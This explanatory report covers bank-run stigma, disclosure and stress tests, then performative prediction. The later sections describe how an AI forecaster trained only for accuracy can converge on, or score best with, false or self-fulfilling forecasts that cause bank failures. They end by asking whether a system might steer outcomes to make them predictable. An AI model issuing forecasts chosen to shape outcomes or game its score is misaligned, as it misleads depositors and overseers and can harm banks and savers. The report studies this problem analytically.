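In July 1932 Congress required the RFC to report new borrowers to it every month. Time magazine reported that John Garner, the Speaker of the House, had forced this clause into the bill. President Hoover planned to veto it, but the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would stay confidential unless Congress decided otherwise. On 22 August the clerk of the House, South Trimble, released the first list anyway, and the *New York Times* printed it.

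Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) explain in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* that this makes a good natural experiment because the date of a bank's loan decided whether the public learned of it. Trimble published every name in the only report he had, which covered loans approved between 21 and 31 July, so a bank that got its loan on 20 July stayed off the first list.

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, compared listed banks with banks left off the lists and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed ones. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, citing an early draft of that study, reports the effect as a 5–7% fall in the ratio of deposits to assets. The fall in deposits could have been larger, because a bank that sells assets to pay its depositors reduces both its deposits and its assets. If such a bank's deposits started at 70% of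 its assets, a 5–7% fall in the ratio would mean that it had lost about 15–20% of its deposits. A bank that paid its depositors with borrowed money would have lost 5–7%.

The comparison is most reliable for the first list. By January 1933 Trimble had published four more lists, which together covered every loan since 21 July and earlier loans above $100,000. Only borrowers with small, early loans therefore stayed secret, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

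The lists also showed depositors that the bank had needed help, which was true and relevant. Some depositors may have withdrawn their money because they now thought the bank was weak, and others because they expected a run. The deposit figures do not separate these motives. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), a working-paper version of Anbil's study, found that the effect faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others. Either motive could explain this, since a bank in a long list of borrowers looks less unusual and attracts less attention.

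Listed banks also lent less. Anbil and Vossmeyer studied 55 of them in the southern states served by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Compared with banks that borrowed only from the Federal Reserve, whose names stayed secret, the listed banks' loans fell by 15.3 percentage points and their securities by 9.8.

The greater harm may have been to banks that never asked for help. In the five states Vossmeyer studied, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied to the RFC for the first time before the lists came out, and only 0.60 a day afterwards. Total requests hardly fell, because existing borrowers kept coming back. Some of the drop in new applicants would have happened anyway, since the banks in most urgent need had probably applied in the first few months. But Vossmeyer still finds a sharp break at the first publication, using a statistical model that allows for the day-to-day trend.

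Publication also changed which banks borrowed from the RFC. In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) found that after the leak only weaker banks with less cash in reserve used the RFC, while stronger ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve. Depositors had treated an RFC loan as a sign of weakness, and it became a more reliable sign once stronger banks stopped taking such loans. Depositors' belief about the lender was therefore self-fulfilling, separately from any run on a particular bank.

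Economists disagree about the overall effect of publishing the lists. Vossmeyer cites a 2001 study by Joseph Mason that found positive effects and a 1995 study by Butkiewicz that found publication cancelled out the RFC's early success. The fear of being seen to borrow has lasted. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) find clear evidence that American banks, especially smaller ones, avoided borrowing from the Federal Reserve for this reason between 2014 and 2024. The reluctance appeared months before the March 2023 runs and had not subsided a year after them.

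India's regulator imposed unusually large penalties on a few commercial banks in 2013. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Bank Penalties Good or Bad for the Financial System?* (2024), such penalties can also shake customers' confidence and lead them to withdraw money from all banks, at least where trust is already low.

### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Savers supplied only about a quarter of its funding, and it raised most of the rest by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and borrowing from other financial institutions. In August 2007, investors worldwide stopped buying mortgage-backed bonds.

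| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 August 2007 | The markets that Northern Rock borrowed from seize up |
| 13 September, evening | The BBC reports that the bank has asked the Bank of England for emergency support |
| 14 September | The authorities confirm the support and describe the bank as solvent; queues form at branches and the website fails |
| 17 September, afternoon | The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guarantees all existing deposits at the bank |
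| 18–19 September | The queues disappear |
| February 2008 | The government nationalises the bank |

Depositors withdrew about £1 billion of their roughly £24 billion on the first day, and more than £4 billion in all before the guarantee took effect. The BBC's report was accurate, and the support was good news in one sense, because it gave the bank more cash to pay depositors. But most savers had not known that the bank needed help until they learned on television that it was getting some. They then saw pictures of other people queuing.

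British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. A saver with £30,000 stood to lose £2,800 if the bank failed, and could expect to wait months for the rest. She could avoid both by queuing for a morning to withdraw her money. The authorities called the bank solvent on the Friday, but people kept queuing. Darling's guarantee removed this reason to queue, even for savers who doubted that the bank was sound.

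The economist Hyun Song Shin points out in *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009) that professional lenders had stopped renewing their loans to Northern Rock weeks before any saver queued, so the queues did not cause its original problem. The bank already depended on state support when the run by savers began, and the run made it need more. Savers kept withdrawing money after the queues had gone, and by the end of 2007 the bank had only about £10.5 billion of their deposits left.

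### The American stress tests of 2009

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In early 2009 American regulators ran one on the 19 largest banking groups. Supervisors normally keep such findings secret, but on 7 May the regulators published the results for each bank, including estimated losses on each type of loan.

In the severe scenario, the 19 groups would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. Yet no run followed, and several of the banks sold new shares within days.

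The main difference from 1932 was that regulators had announced beforehand how a bank's shortfall would be fixed. The bank would have six months to raise the money from investors, and if it could not, the Treasury would provide it. In terms of the model bank, the government had promised to raise θ, the share of deposits a bank can pay out without failing, wherever θ was too low. Nine of the ten banks met their targets without new government money, and the Treasury put more capital into the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC.

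The promise probably mattered more than the detail, but the detail was useful too, partly because a test that passed all 19 banks would have been harder to believe. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices reacted to the unexpected part of the shortfall.

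The stress tests are only loosely comparable to the other two cases. The government had raised the limit on deposit insurance and guaranteed new bank debt the previous autumn, so few ordinary depositors had a reason to run in May 2009. Share prices had also been recovering since March. The tests therefore show that detailed bad news need not start a panic when the government supports the banks, but they can't show what publishing the same results would have done without that support.

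### Choosing what to reveal

A regulator that knows more than the public can publish all, some or none of what it knows. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, study this choice for banks that must raise a certain amount of cash by selling an asset. In their model, buyers pay the average asset value among all banks with the same published score.

Suppose that each of 100 banks needs £1.00. Half have an asset worth £1.20 and half have one worth £0.90, and at first even the banks do not know which they have. If the regulator publishes nothing, every asset sells for the average of £1.05 and all the banks survive. If it publishes each bank's result, the 50 banks with the £0.90 asset fail. Publishing nothing is therefore best in better times, when the average asset is worth more than each bank needs.

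If the weak banks' assets are worth only £0.60, the average falls to £0.90 and every bank fails without disclosure. Full disclosure saves the 50 strong banks. But the regulator can save 75 banks by giving a pass to all the strong ones and 25 of the weak ones, because assets with a pass are then worth £1.00 on average. Buyers who know the rule are not deceived, since the assets are worth what they expect on average. The best rule is more complicated when banks know their own quality, because a strong bank may refuse to sell at the average price.

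That model has no depositors deciding whether to run. Goldstein and Huang (2016) add the coordination problem in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*. A policymaker commits in advance to abandon a regime, such as a currency peg, if the fundamentals are below some level. If the policymaker keeps the peg, every speculator learns that the fundamentals are at least that good. The policymaker can set the level so that nobody attacks the peg if it is kept.

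In *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) assume that people will coordinate on whichever equilibrium is worst for the policymaker. They find that the best policy leaves no doubt about what others will do, although people may still disagree about how strong the bank is. Everyone stays after a pass and leaves after a fail. Under some conditions the best test is pass or fail with a single cutoff, but under others the policymaker does better by passing some banks that are weaker than some it fails.

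### A pass mark for the model bank

We can use the model bank to see when one such announcement works. Let c = 0.5, so a depositor withdraws if she thinks the chance of failure is above one half. Without public news, the failure threshold derived earlier is 0.5. Now suppose a regulator announces that θ is at least 0.3, and everyone believes it.

For any possible threshold θ\*, a depositor whose signal is exactly at the matching cutoff used to put the chance of failure at 1 − θ\*. Part of that chance, q, came from the possibility that θ was below 0.3:

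q = Φ(√β(0.3 − θ\*) − Φ⁻¹(θ\*)).

The announcement rules that possibility out. Removing q from the cases in which the bank fails, and from the total, changes her estimate to

(1 − θ\* − q)/(1 − q).

A run equilibrium exists only if this equals 0.5 at some threshold above 0.3. The table gives her estimate for two levels of private precision, with typical errors of 0.5 (√β = 2) and 0.1 (√β = 10).

| Possible threshold θ\* | Chance of failure before the announcement | After it, √β = 2 | After it, √β = 10 |
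| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 65% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 55% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 24% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 23% | 30% |

With √β = 2, the chance never rises above about 25%. Whatever cutoff the others use, a depositor at that cutoff prefers to stay, so no run equilibrium remains. Everybody stays, and banks between 0.3 and 0.5 survive when they would have failed without the announcement.

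With √β = 10, the chance reaches 50% at thresholds of about 0.42 and 0.48. The lower threshold is unstable, but the upper one still gives a run equilibrium in which banks with strengths between 0.3 and 0.48 fail. Everyone staying is also an equilibrium, because a bank of strength 0.3 cannot fail if nobody withdraws. The announcement here makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it, so a regulator who plans for the worst, as Inostroza and Pavan assume regulators do, would not rely on it.

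The announcement has less effect on well-informed depositors because it adds less to what they already know. A depositor at the old cutoff of 0.5 thought the chance that θ was below 0.3 was 34% with √β = 2, but about 2% with √β = 10. A slightly stricter line of 0.31 would remove the run equilibrium at √β = 10, but if private errors were typically 0.02, the line would have to be about 0.45.

Banks below the line lose more deposits as a result. Once depositors know that θ is below 0.3, all of them withdraw. At √β = 2, a bank of strength 0.2 would lose about 73% of its deposits without the announcement and all of them with it. Every bank below 0.3 would have failed anyway, but a line at 0.6 would also close banks that would otherwise have survived. Banks between 0.5 and 0.6 would stay open if the regulator said nothing, but failing the test would start a run that closes them.

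A regulator should therefore set the line no higher than necessary. With √β = 2, a line at 0 would be enough, and the only banks to fail the test would be those that would fail even if nobody withdrew. Alternatively, the government can supply capital, as in 2009. Cash worth 10% of deposits would lift a bank from 0.2 to 0.3, and the regulator could then truthfully pass it.

### When silence is bad news

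One objection to selective disclosure is that depositors will notice what a regulator leaves out. If strong banks can prove their strength, they will, and depositors will conclude that any bank that publishes nothing is weak. The strongest of the remaining banks then have a reason to publish too, and the same reasoning applies to the next strongest after them.

American banks that reopened late in 1933 attracted fewer new deposits, although nobody had announced that they were weak. President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March and let them reopen as inspectors approved them. In *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) found that deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened first than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later, and that this difference lasted for a decade.

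Withholding information is safer if it covers every bank, because depositors then learn nothing about their own bank from the lack of disclosure. In the same crisis, federal regulators let banks skip a round of published accounts, and New York's state regulator stopped collecting and publishing its own banks' accounts for two years. In *Why Financial Crises Recur*, Gorton and Zhang (2025) defend this kind of secrecy more generally, arguing that banks have to be opaque to produce safe short-term debt and that lawmakers make crises worse by demanding the transparency that suits other companies.

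The drawback is that depositors cannot discipline a bank they know nothing about. In *Bank Transparency and Deposit Flows*, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) observe that both supporters and critics of transparency expect deposits to respond more to performance at transparent banks. Supporters think this means depositors are monitoring managers, while critics think it makes deposits less like money. SVB's annual report gave a true figure for its losses, but depositors ignored it for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with either view.

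Secrecy may also not last. Anbil concludes that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers, but the RFC's borrowers had been promised secrecy and were named anyway. After the 2008 crisis, the news company Bloomberg sued for the names of banks that had borrowed from the Federal Reserve, and won. American law now requires the Fed to publish such names after about two years, so a bank deciding whether to borrow has to consider what its depositors will think when they find out.

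### When a pass stops meaning anything

A regulator that wants to prevent runs will be tempted to pass weak banks. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the next round in July 2011, but France and Belgium had to break it up that October. These tests had assumed that European governments would repay the bonds that banks planned to keep, even though default on those bonds was the risk investors feared most. The regulators may have believed this assumption, but after these failures investors had less reason to trust the next pass.

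The model bank gives a rough idea of how lenient a test can be and still work. Suppose depositors with √β = 2 know that the regulator passes every bank above 0.3 and some weaker ones at random.

| Share of banks below 0.3 that pass | Failure threshold for banks with a pass |
| --- | --- |
| None | No run |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 43% | 0.30 |
| 62% | 0.40 |
| All | 0.50 |

If a fifth of the weak banks pass, every bank above the line still survives, and so do the banks between 0.2 and 0.3 that pass. Goldstein and Leitner find the same benefit from mixing weak banks with strong ones. If more than 43% of the weak banks pass, some banks above the line start to fail again, and if every bank passes, the test has no effect.

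These figures assume that depositors know the regulator's rule. A regulator that claims to be strict but is secretly lenient can save more banks at first, because depositors believe that no weak bank has passed. When one of the passed banks fails, depositors will doubt all the others, including the sound ones, probably in the middle of a crisis. An AI company whose chatbot called every bank safe would face the same problem.

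### Advice to open a second account, December 2026

Officials also give advice that affects where people keep their money but doesn't assess any bank. On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, said on BBC radio that people might consider a second bank account in case a cyberattack or technical failure cut them off from their main one. "I personally do have two bank accounts," he said, according to YAC News' *AI minister suggests second bank accounts as outages hit banking* (2026).

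He also offered reassurance, describing British banks as "some of the best protected institutions globally" (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). A month earlier he had called a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and warned that public bodies and companies were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*).

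Prime Minister Andy Burnham's spokesman said the same day that these were Narayan's personal words, not official guidance, and would not say whether Burnham had a second account. But Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, had given similar advice in November. In a preparedness campaign launched in October, the government asks households to keep some cash at home in case electronic payments fail.

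Two recent disruptions gave reason for the advice. Six days before Narayan spoke, the department that pays British pensions and benefits took its online services down after an attack that Burnham said involved AI tools. On 20 October, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted Revolut, HSBC and several Lloyds Banking Group brands. Having a second account did not help one customer of both Lloyds and Revolut, who could not reach any money that morning because both relied on the same cloud provider.

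Narayan's reason for a second account was worry about access to money, which differs from a depositor's reason to run. He did not suggest that any bank might be unable to pay its debts. A second account also does not become more useful to one person when others open theirs, so the advice does not create the strategic complementarity behind a run. If many people followed it, money would move between banks in both directions and many of the transfers would cancel out, although banks with few new customers could lose some deposits.

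The advice became firmer as it spread. Narayan had suggested that people consider a second account. In Woollacott's headline this became an instruction to open one, and in IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026) it became a "should". The spokesman's correction also spread, appearing under the IBTimes headline and in the summary of a Turkish report the same day, Haberler's *İngiltere'de Bakan Narayan siber risklere karşı ikinci banka hesabını önerdi* (2026).

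## A forecaster trained only for accuracy: what performative prediction says

The regulators who published the 2009 stress tests knew that their announcement would affect the banks it described, so they promised capital to the weak ones. A forecasting system trained only for accuracy is not rewarded for limiting the harm its forecasts might do. It scores well when its forecast matches what happens, even if a forecast of failure caused the failure. The theory of performative prediction describes which forecasts this kind of training produces when predictions change the distribution of the outcomes they predict.

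### Whether a published forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, partly because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that two papers tried to answer him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

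Suppose a candidate would get 64% of the vote if the published forecast were 60%, and 76% if it were 80%. The first forecast is too low and the second is too high. If her vote share changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast between the two is exactly right, which makes it a fixed point.

John Muth built on these proofs in 1961 when he proposed that people's expectations match what economic theory predicts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that Modigliani and Simon disliked this theory of rational expectations. It also reports an objection to their proofs, which is that real social reactions are rarely continuous. For example, at the small bank with 100 depositors, 10 leave if the forecast is 27, and all 100 leave if it is 30.

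The objection matters less for bank runs than for elections, because a higher forecast of failure makes failure more likely. On a graph of the true chance of failure against the published forecast, a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve never falls, it can only jump upwards, so it cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so a correct forecast exists even if depositors react abruptly to small changes in the forecast.

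But the 1954 results don't show which fixed point a forecaster will reach if there are several. They also don't show how to find one, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

### Retraining on outcomes that the forecast caused

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In its example, a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender charges him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. When the lender later retrains the model on its own loans, the data include defaults that the model helped to cause.

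Their framework needs three ingredients. Let m be a model's settings, D(m) the distribution of outcomes once people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ(z; m) the model's loss, or error, on an outcome z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the outcomes it brings about:

PR(m) = E[ℓ(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m).

A model can be performatively optimal without being performatively stable, and vice versa. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the outcomes it brings about itself. It is stable if no other model would have had a lower loss on the outcomes that this model brought about.

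Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the outcomes, fit a new model to them and deploy that. A stable model is one that this process leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. (This β is unrelated to the precision of private signals in the model bank.) Each round of retraining then cuts the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

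The condition is simple for a yes-or-no event such as a bank failure. Let p be the published probability of failure and f(p) the true probability once people have reacted to it. With squared error, the loss is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. For this loss, β and γ are both 2, so γ/β = 1, and ε is the steepest slope of f. Retraining therefore converges to a single forecast if the slope is below 1 everywhere, meaning that raising the forecast by ten points always raises the true probability by less than ten.

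Without such a condition, retraining can keep switching between the same forecasts. Suppose a government rescues every bank whose forecast chance of failure is 50% or more, and every other bank in the group fails. A forecast of 100% leads to a rescue, so the retrained forecast is 0%. The banks then fail, so the next forecast is 100%, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues use the same reaction, in an example that doesn't involve banks, to show that there may be no stable forecast.

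### A bank with three correct forecasts

Bank runs go wrong in a different way, because here the forecast and the outcome move in the same direction. Suppose the true probability of failure after a forecast p is

f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−8(p − 0.5))).

This S-shaped curve is an invented example. Readers react little to small changes in forecasts near 0 or 1, but strongly to changes around 0.5, where the slope is 2. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, so each of these forecasts would be correct if published.

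A hypothetical system publishes failure forecasts for a large group of similar banks and retrains every year on how many failed. If it is trained to minimize squared error, its best new forecast is last year's failure rate. If the system starts at 0.45, about 40% of the banks fail, so the next forecast is 0.40. Later forecasts are 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07, and they settle at 0.02. If it starts at 0.55, the forecasts climb through 0.60, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93 to 0.98. A difference of ten percentage points in the starting forecast leads to a difference of 96 points in the final failure rate.

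The retraining process isn't designed to produce either result. At each step the system corrects its forecast to match the data, as a good forecaster should. A forecast at the middle fixed point, 0.5, is also correct, but any small error there grows, as it did at the balancing point near 28 in the bank with 100 depositors.

If the 8 in the formula is replaced with 3, the slope never exceeds 0.75. The curve then crosses the diagonal only at 0.5, and retraining moves the forecast there from any starting point. So whether a forecaster can cause a bank to fail by predicting it depends on how strongly readers react, not on the forecaster's skill.

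The fixed points also depend on the strength of the bank. The formula's midpoint, the forecast at which the bank has an even chance of failing, is 0.5, but it would be lower for a weaker bank. At a midpoint of 0.4, the safe fixed point rises to about 0.06 and the tipping point falls to about 0.29. At 0.3, the safe fixed point disappears, and the only correct forecast is 99.6%. An honest forecaster then cannot give a reassuring forecast, even though the bank would have only an 8% chance of failing if everyone read a forecast of zero.

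### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

Accuracy does not help to choose between the outer fixed points. When a forecaster announces p, the expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)².

The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the outcome is and is largest when failure and survival are equally likely. The term (f(p) − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The numbers for the curve with 8 are as follows.

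| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Error from unpredictability | Error from a false forecast | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.8% | 0.0177 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 25% | 11.9% | 0.1050 | 0.0171 | 0.122 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 100% | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |

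A forecaster whose banks nearly all survive gets the same score as one whose banks nearly all fail. Both could score slightly better by announcing a certainty that isn't true. Announcing a 0% chance of failure instead of 2.1% adds a small error, because some banks still fail, but it also calms depositors a little and makes the outcome more predictable. The added predictability improves the score more than the error worsens it.

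The conflict is much sharper for the curve with 3. The only honest forecast is 50%, which has the worst available score, an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would be false but scores better, at 0.18. Both get the same score even though announcing 0% cuts the bank's chance of failure from 50% to 18% and announcing 100% raises it to 82%.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example of this problem, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. This happens when the sensitivity is between half the limit γ/β and the full limit, which for the S-shaped curve corresponds to a slope at 0.5 of between one half and 1. Forecasts that have stopped changing can therefore still have the worst possible score.

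Smaller influence leads to smaller distortions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is well-behaved, stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low. One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends slightly on the forecast. With a slope of 0.1 and suitable values for the other parameters, the honest forecast is 72.2%, while the best-scoring forecast is 75%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. Few people would notice the difference. Similarly, a forecaster with little influence over a bank would distort its forecast only slightly.

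### Scoring rules when the forecast changes the event

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected reward by reporting their true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and developers use it to train language models to predict text. The guarantee that honest reporting earns the best expected reward depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event, an assumption that John McCarthy stated in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

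*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. The paper was motivated by a proposal in AI safety to build "oracle" systems that only answer questions and make forecasts, on the theory that they would be safer than systems that act. It calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, or equivalently, if it is a fixed point.

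One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run. Its correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the reaction curve is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09. But the lowest error on this curve is 0.054, which the newspaper gets by announcing that a run is certain, making the true chance 94.6%. Its lowest error with a low forecast is about 0.078, from announcing roughly 3%. The best forecast under the logarithmic score is also high, at about 97%. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the curve to illustrate multiple fixed points, and a small change to it would be enough to make a low forecast score best instead of the harmful one.

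They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is some reaction under which the only honest forecast does not get the best score, even when the reaction is weak enough to have just one fixed point. Under fairly mild conditions on how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In a simulation with five possible outcomes, they drew 1,000 random reactions and solved 948 of them. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

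With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can fix this. If the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react, an exponential rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But under this rule, some errors affect the score vastly more than others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this drawback. A model trained with such a rule might become less accurate at probabilities where errors barely affect its score.

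No scoring rule can ensure near-honest predictions for three outcomes. This is a serious limit for banks, since a bank in trouble can survive, fail or get a government rescue. Even for two outcomes, if there are several fixed points, a rule that ensures near-honesty always favours the highest or the lowest, whatever happens to depositors there. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in its model.

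### When accuracy and welfare conflict

So far we have considered how a forecast affects each bank as a whole. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, model the individuals who read it. In their game, a group avoids a possible disaster only if enough members give something up to cooperate. Each member reads a forecast of what the others will do, believes it and chooses the action that is best for her.

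Suppose a group of 100 people needs 50 of them to cooperate. If the forecast is 70 cooperators, nobody cooperates, because everyone concludes that the group will manage without them. If the forecast is 30, nobody cooperates, because everyone concludes that the effort is hopeless. Only a forecast of exactly 50 sustains cooperation through retraining, because each of the 50 expected cooperators knows the group would fail without them. If every first forecast from 0 to 100 is equally likely, then in 100 cases out of 101 retraining ends with no cooperation and a perfectly accurate forecast of zero.

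Góis and colleagues prove that this holds for large groups in general. Retraining settles within two rounds, and the chance that it settles on zero cooperation approaches certainty as the group grows. In simulations with 20 people connected in a network, systems trained for accuracy also led to very little cooperation unless the number of cooperators needed was low. Systems trained for the group's welfare produced better outcomes for the group but less accurate forecasts. People in this model stop trusting a forecaster that is often wrong, so these systems could not just announce whatever would help. In one small example, the best policy for welfare builds up trust, uses it up on inaccurate forecasts and then builds it up again.

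The result carries over to banks only in part. In the cooperation game, people are tempted to let others do the cooperating, so the good outcome is hard to keep. Depositors have no such temptation, since staying is best for each of them if the others stay. At the bank with 100 depositors, the forecast of 10 withdrawals is accurate, good for everyone and stable under retraining. But if the first forecast were equally likely to be any number from 10 to 100, retraining would end in a run about four times out of five.

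A real forecaster trained on ordinary years would start near 10 rather than at random, because most banks do not have runs, and it would stay there. The danger is greater when the system learned from a crisis, or when a sound bank's accounts resemble those of banks that failed.

Forecasts can also help people coordinate. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2019) studies assistants that forecast crowding on roads or in cafeterias. The paper proves that if users trust the assistant and act on its forecasts, a perfect forecast leads them to an equilibrium. The forecast spares each user the work of guessing what the others will do. The paper notes that this equilibrium need not be a good one.

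They also show how a naive assistant fails when two people choose between two time slots and want to avoid each other. If the assistant repeats yesterday's outcome as today's forecast, both people switch to the empty slot every day and meet there. They propose moving the forecast only part of the way towards the latest outcome. They tried this in a campus cafeteria with about 400 customers a day. Over 35 days, the mean squared error was 69.6, compared with 74.3 for a forecast based on the long-run average. This is weak evidence, because they tested the two methods in different periods and only 15 to 45 people a day used the app.

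Gradual updating would help less with a bank than with the cafeteria. Cafeteria customers avoid a crowd, so their reactions overshoot, and smaller updates reduce the swings. Depositors follow a crowd, so smaller updates slow the forecast's movement without changing where it ends. With the S-shaped curve, a forecast that starts at 0.55 and moves halfway each year still ends at 0.98, though the delay might give a regulator time to act.

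Geiger and colleagues also noticed that the raw squared error can be lower away from a fixed point, so in their theory they judge an assistant by the gap between its forecast and the expected outcome. This measure removes the reward for a false forecast, but it gives a perfect score to both 2% and 98%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has largely settled whether a learning system can find correct forecasts, and the answer is more favourable than Morgenstern expected. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. This holds however people react, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in their behaviour, as long as the algorithm may choose its forecasts partly at random.

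He then shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the true chance of an event is one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and its forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Forecasting 0% or 100% would give a squared error of 0.01.

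Finding even one stable model can also be very hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once sensitivity slightly exceeds the limit γ/β, the problem becomes as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for doing that and doubt one exists. The result concerns models with many settings. For one bank and one probability, a forecaster that knew the reaction curve could find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities. The difficulty would arise for a system that forecasts hundreds of banks at once, where a warning about one moves deposits to others.

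Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by using many models instead of one. They consider learning methods with "no regret", whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, have this property under standard conditions. Farina and Perdomo prove that picking at random among all the models such a method has produced gives a mixture that is close to stable and gets closer as training goes on. They assume nothing about how people react.

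In the example of the government that rescues banks, a no-regret forecaster would put the chance of failure close to 50%, sometimes just above, which leads to a rescue, and sometimes just below, which leads to a failure. About half of the banks fail, so 50% is the single forecast that would have scored best on those outcomes.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true in the sense that the forecasts settle down, but the theorem does not determine which stable outcome they reach. For depositors, a forecast that has settled at 98% is the result of a runaway loop.

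*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the same ideas to language models whose updates change their own future training data. A chatbot's answers about a bank could do this if withdrawals followed and news stories about them became training data. The paper also stresses estimating from data how sensitive outcomes are to the model. For a bank, this sensitivity is the slope of the reaction curve, which determines whether there is one correct forecast or several.

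### Drift and steering

Two claims about AI forecasters are easy to confuse. The first is that ordinary training can drift to a harmful fixed point without anything in the system aiming for it. The second is that a system might choose forecasts because they make the world easier to predict.

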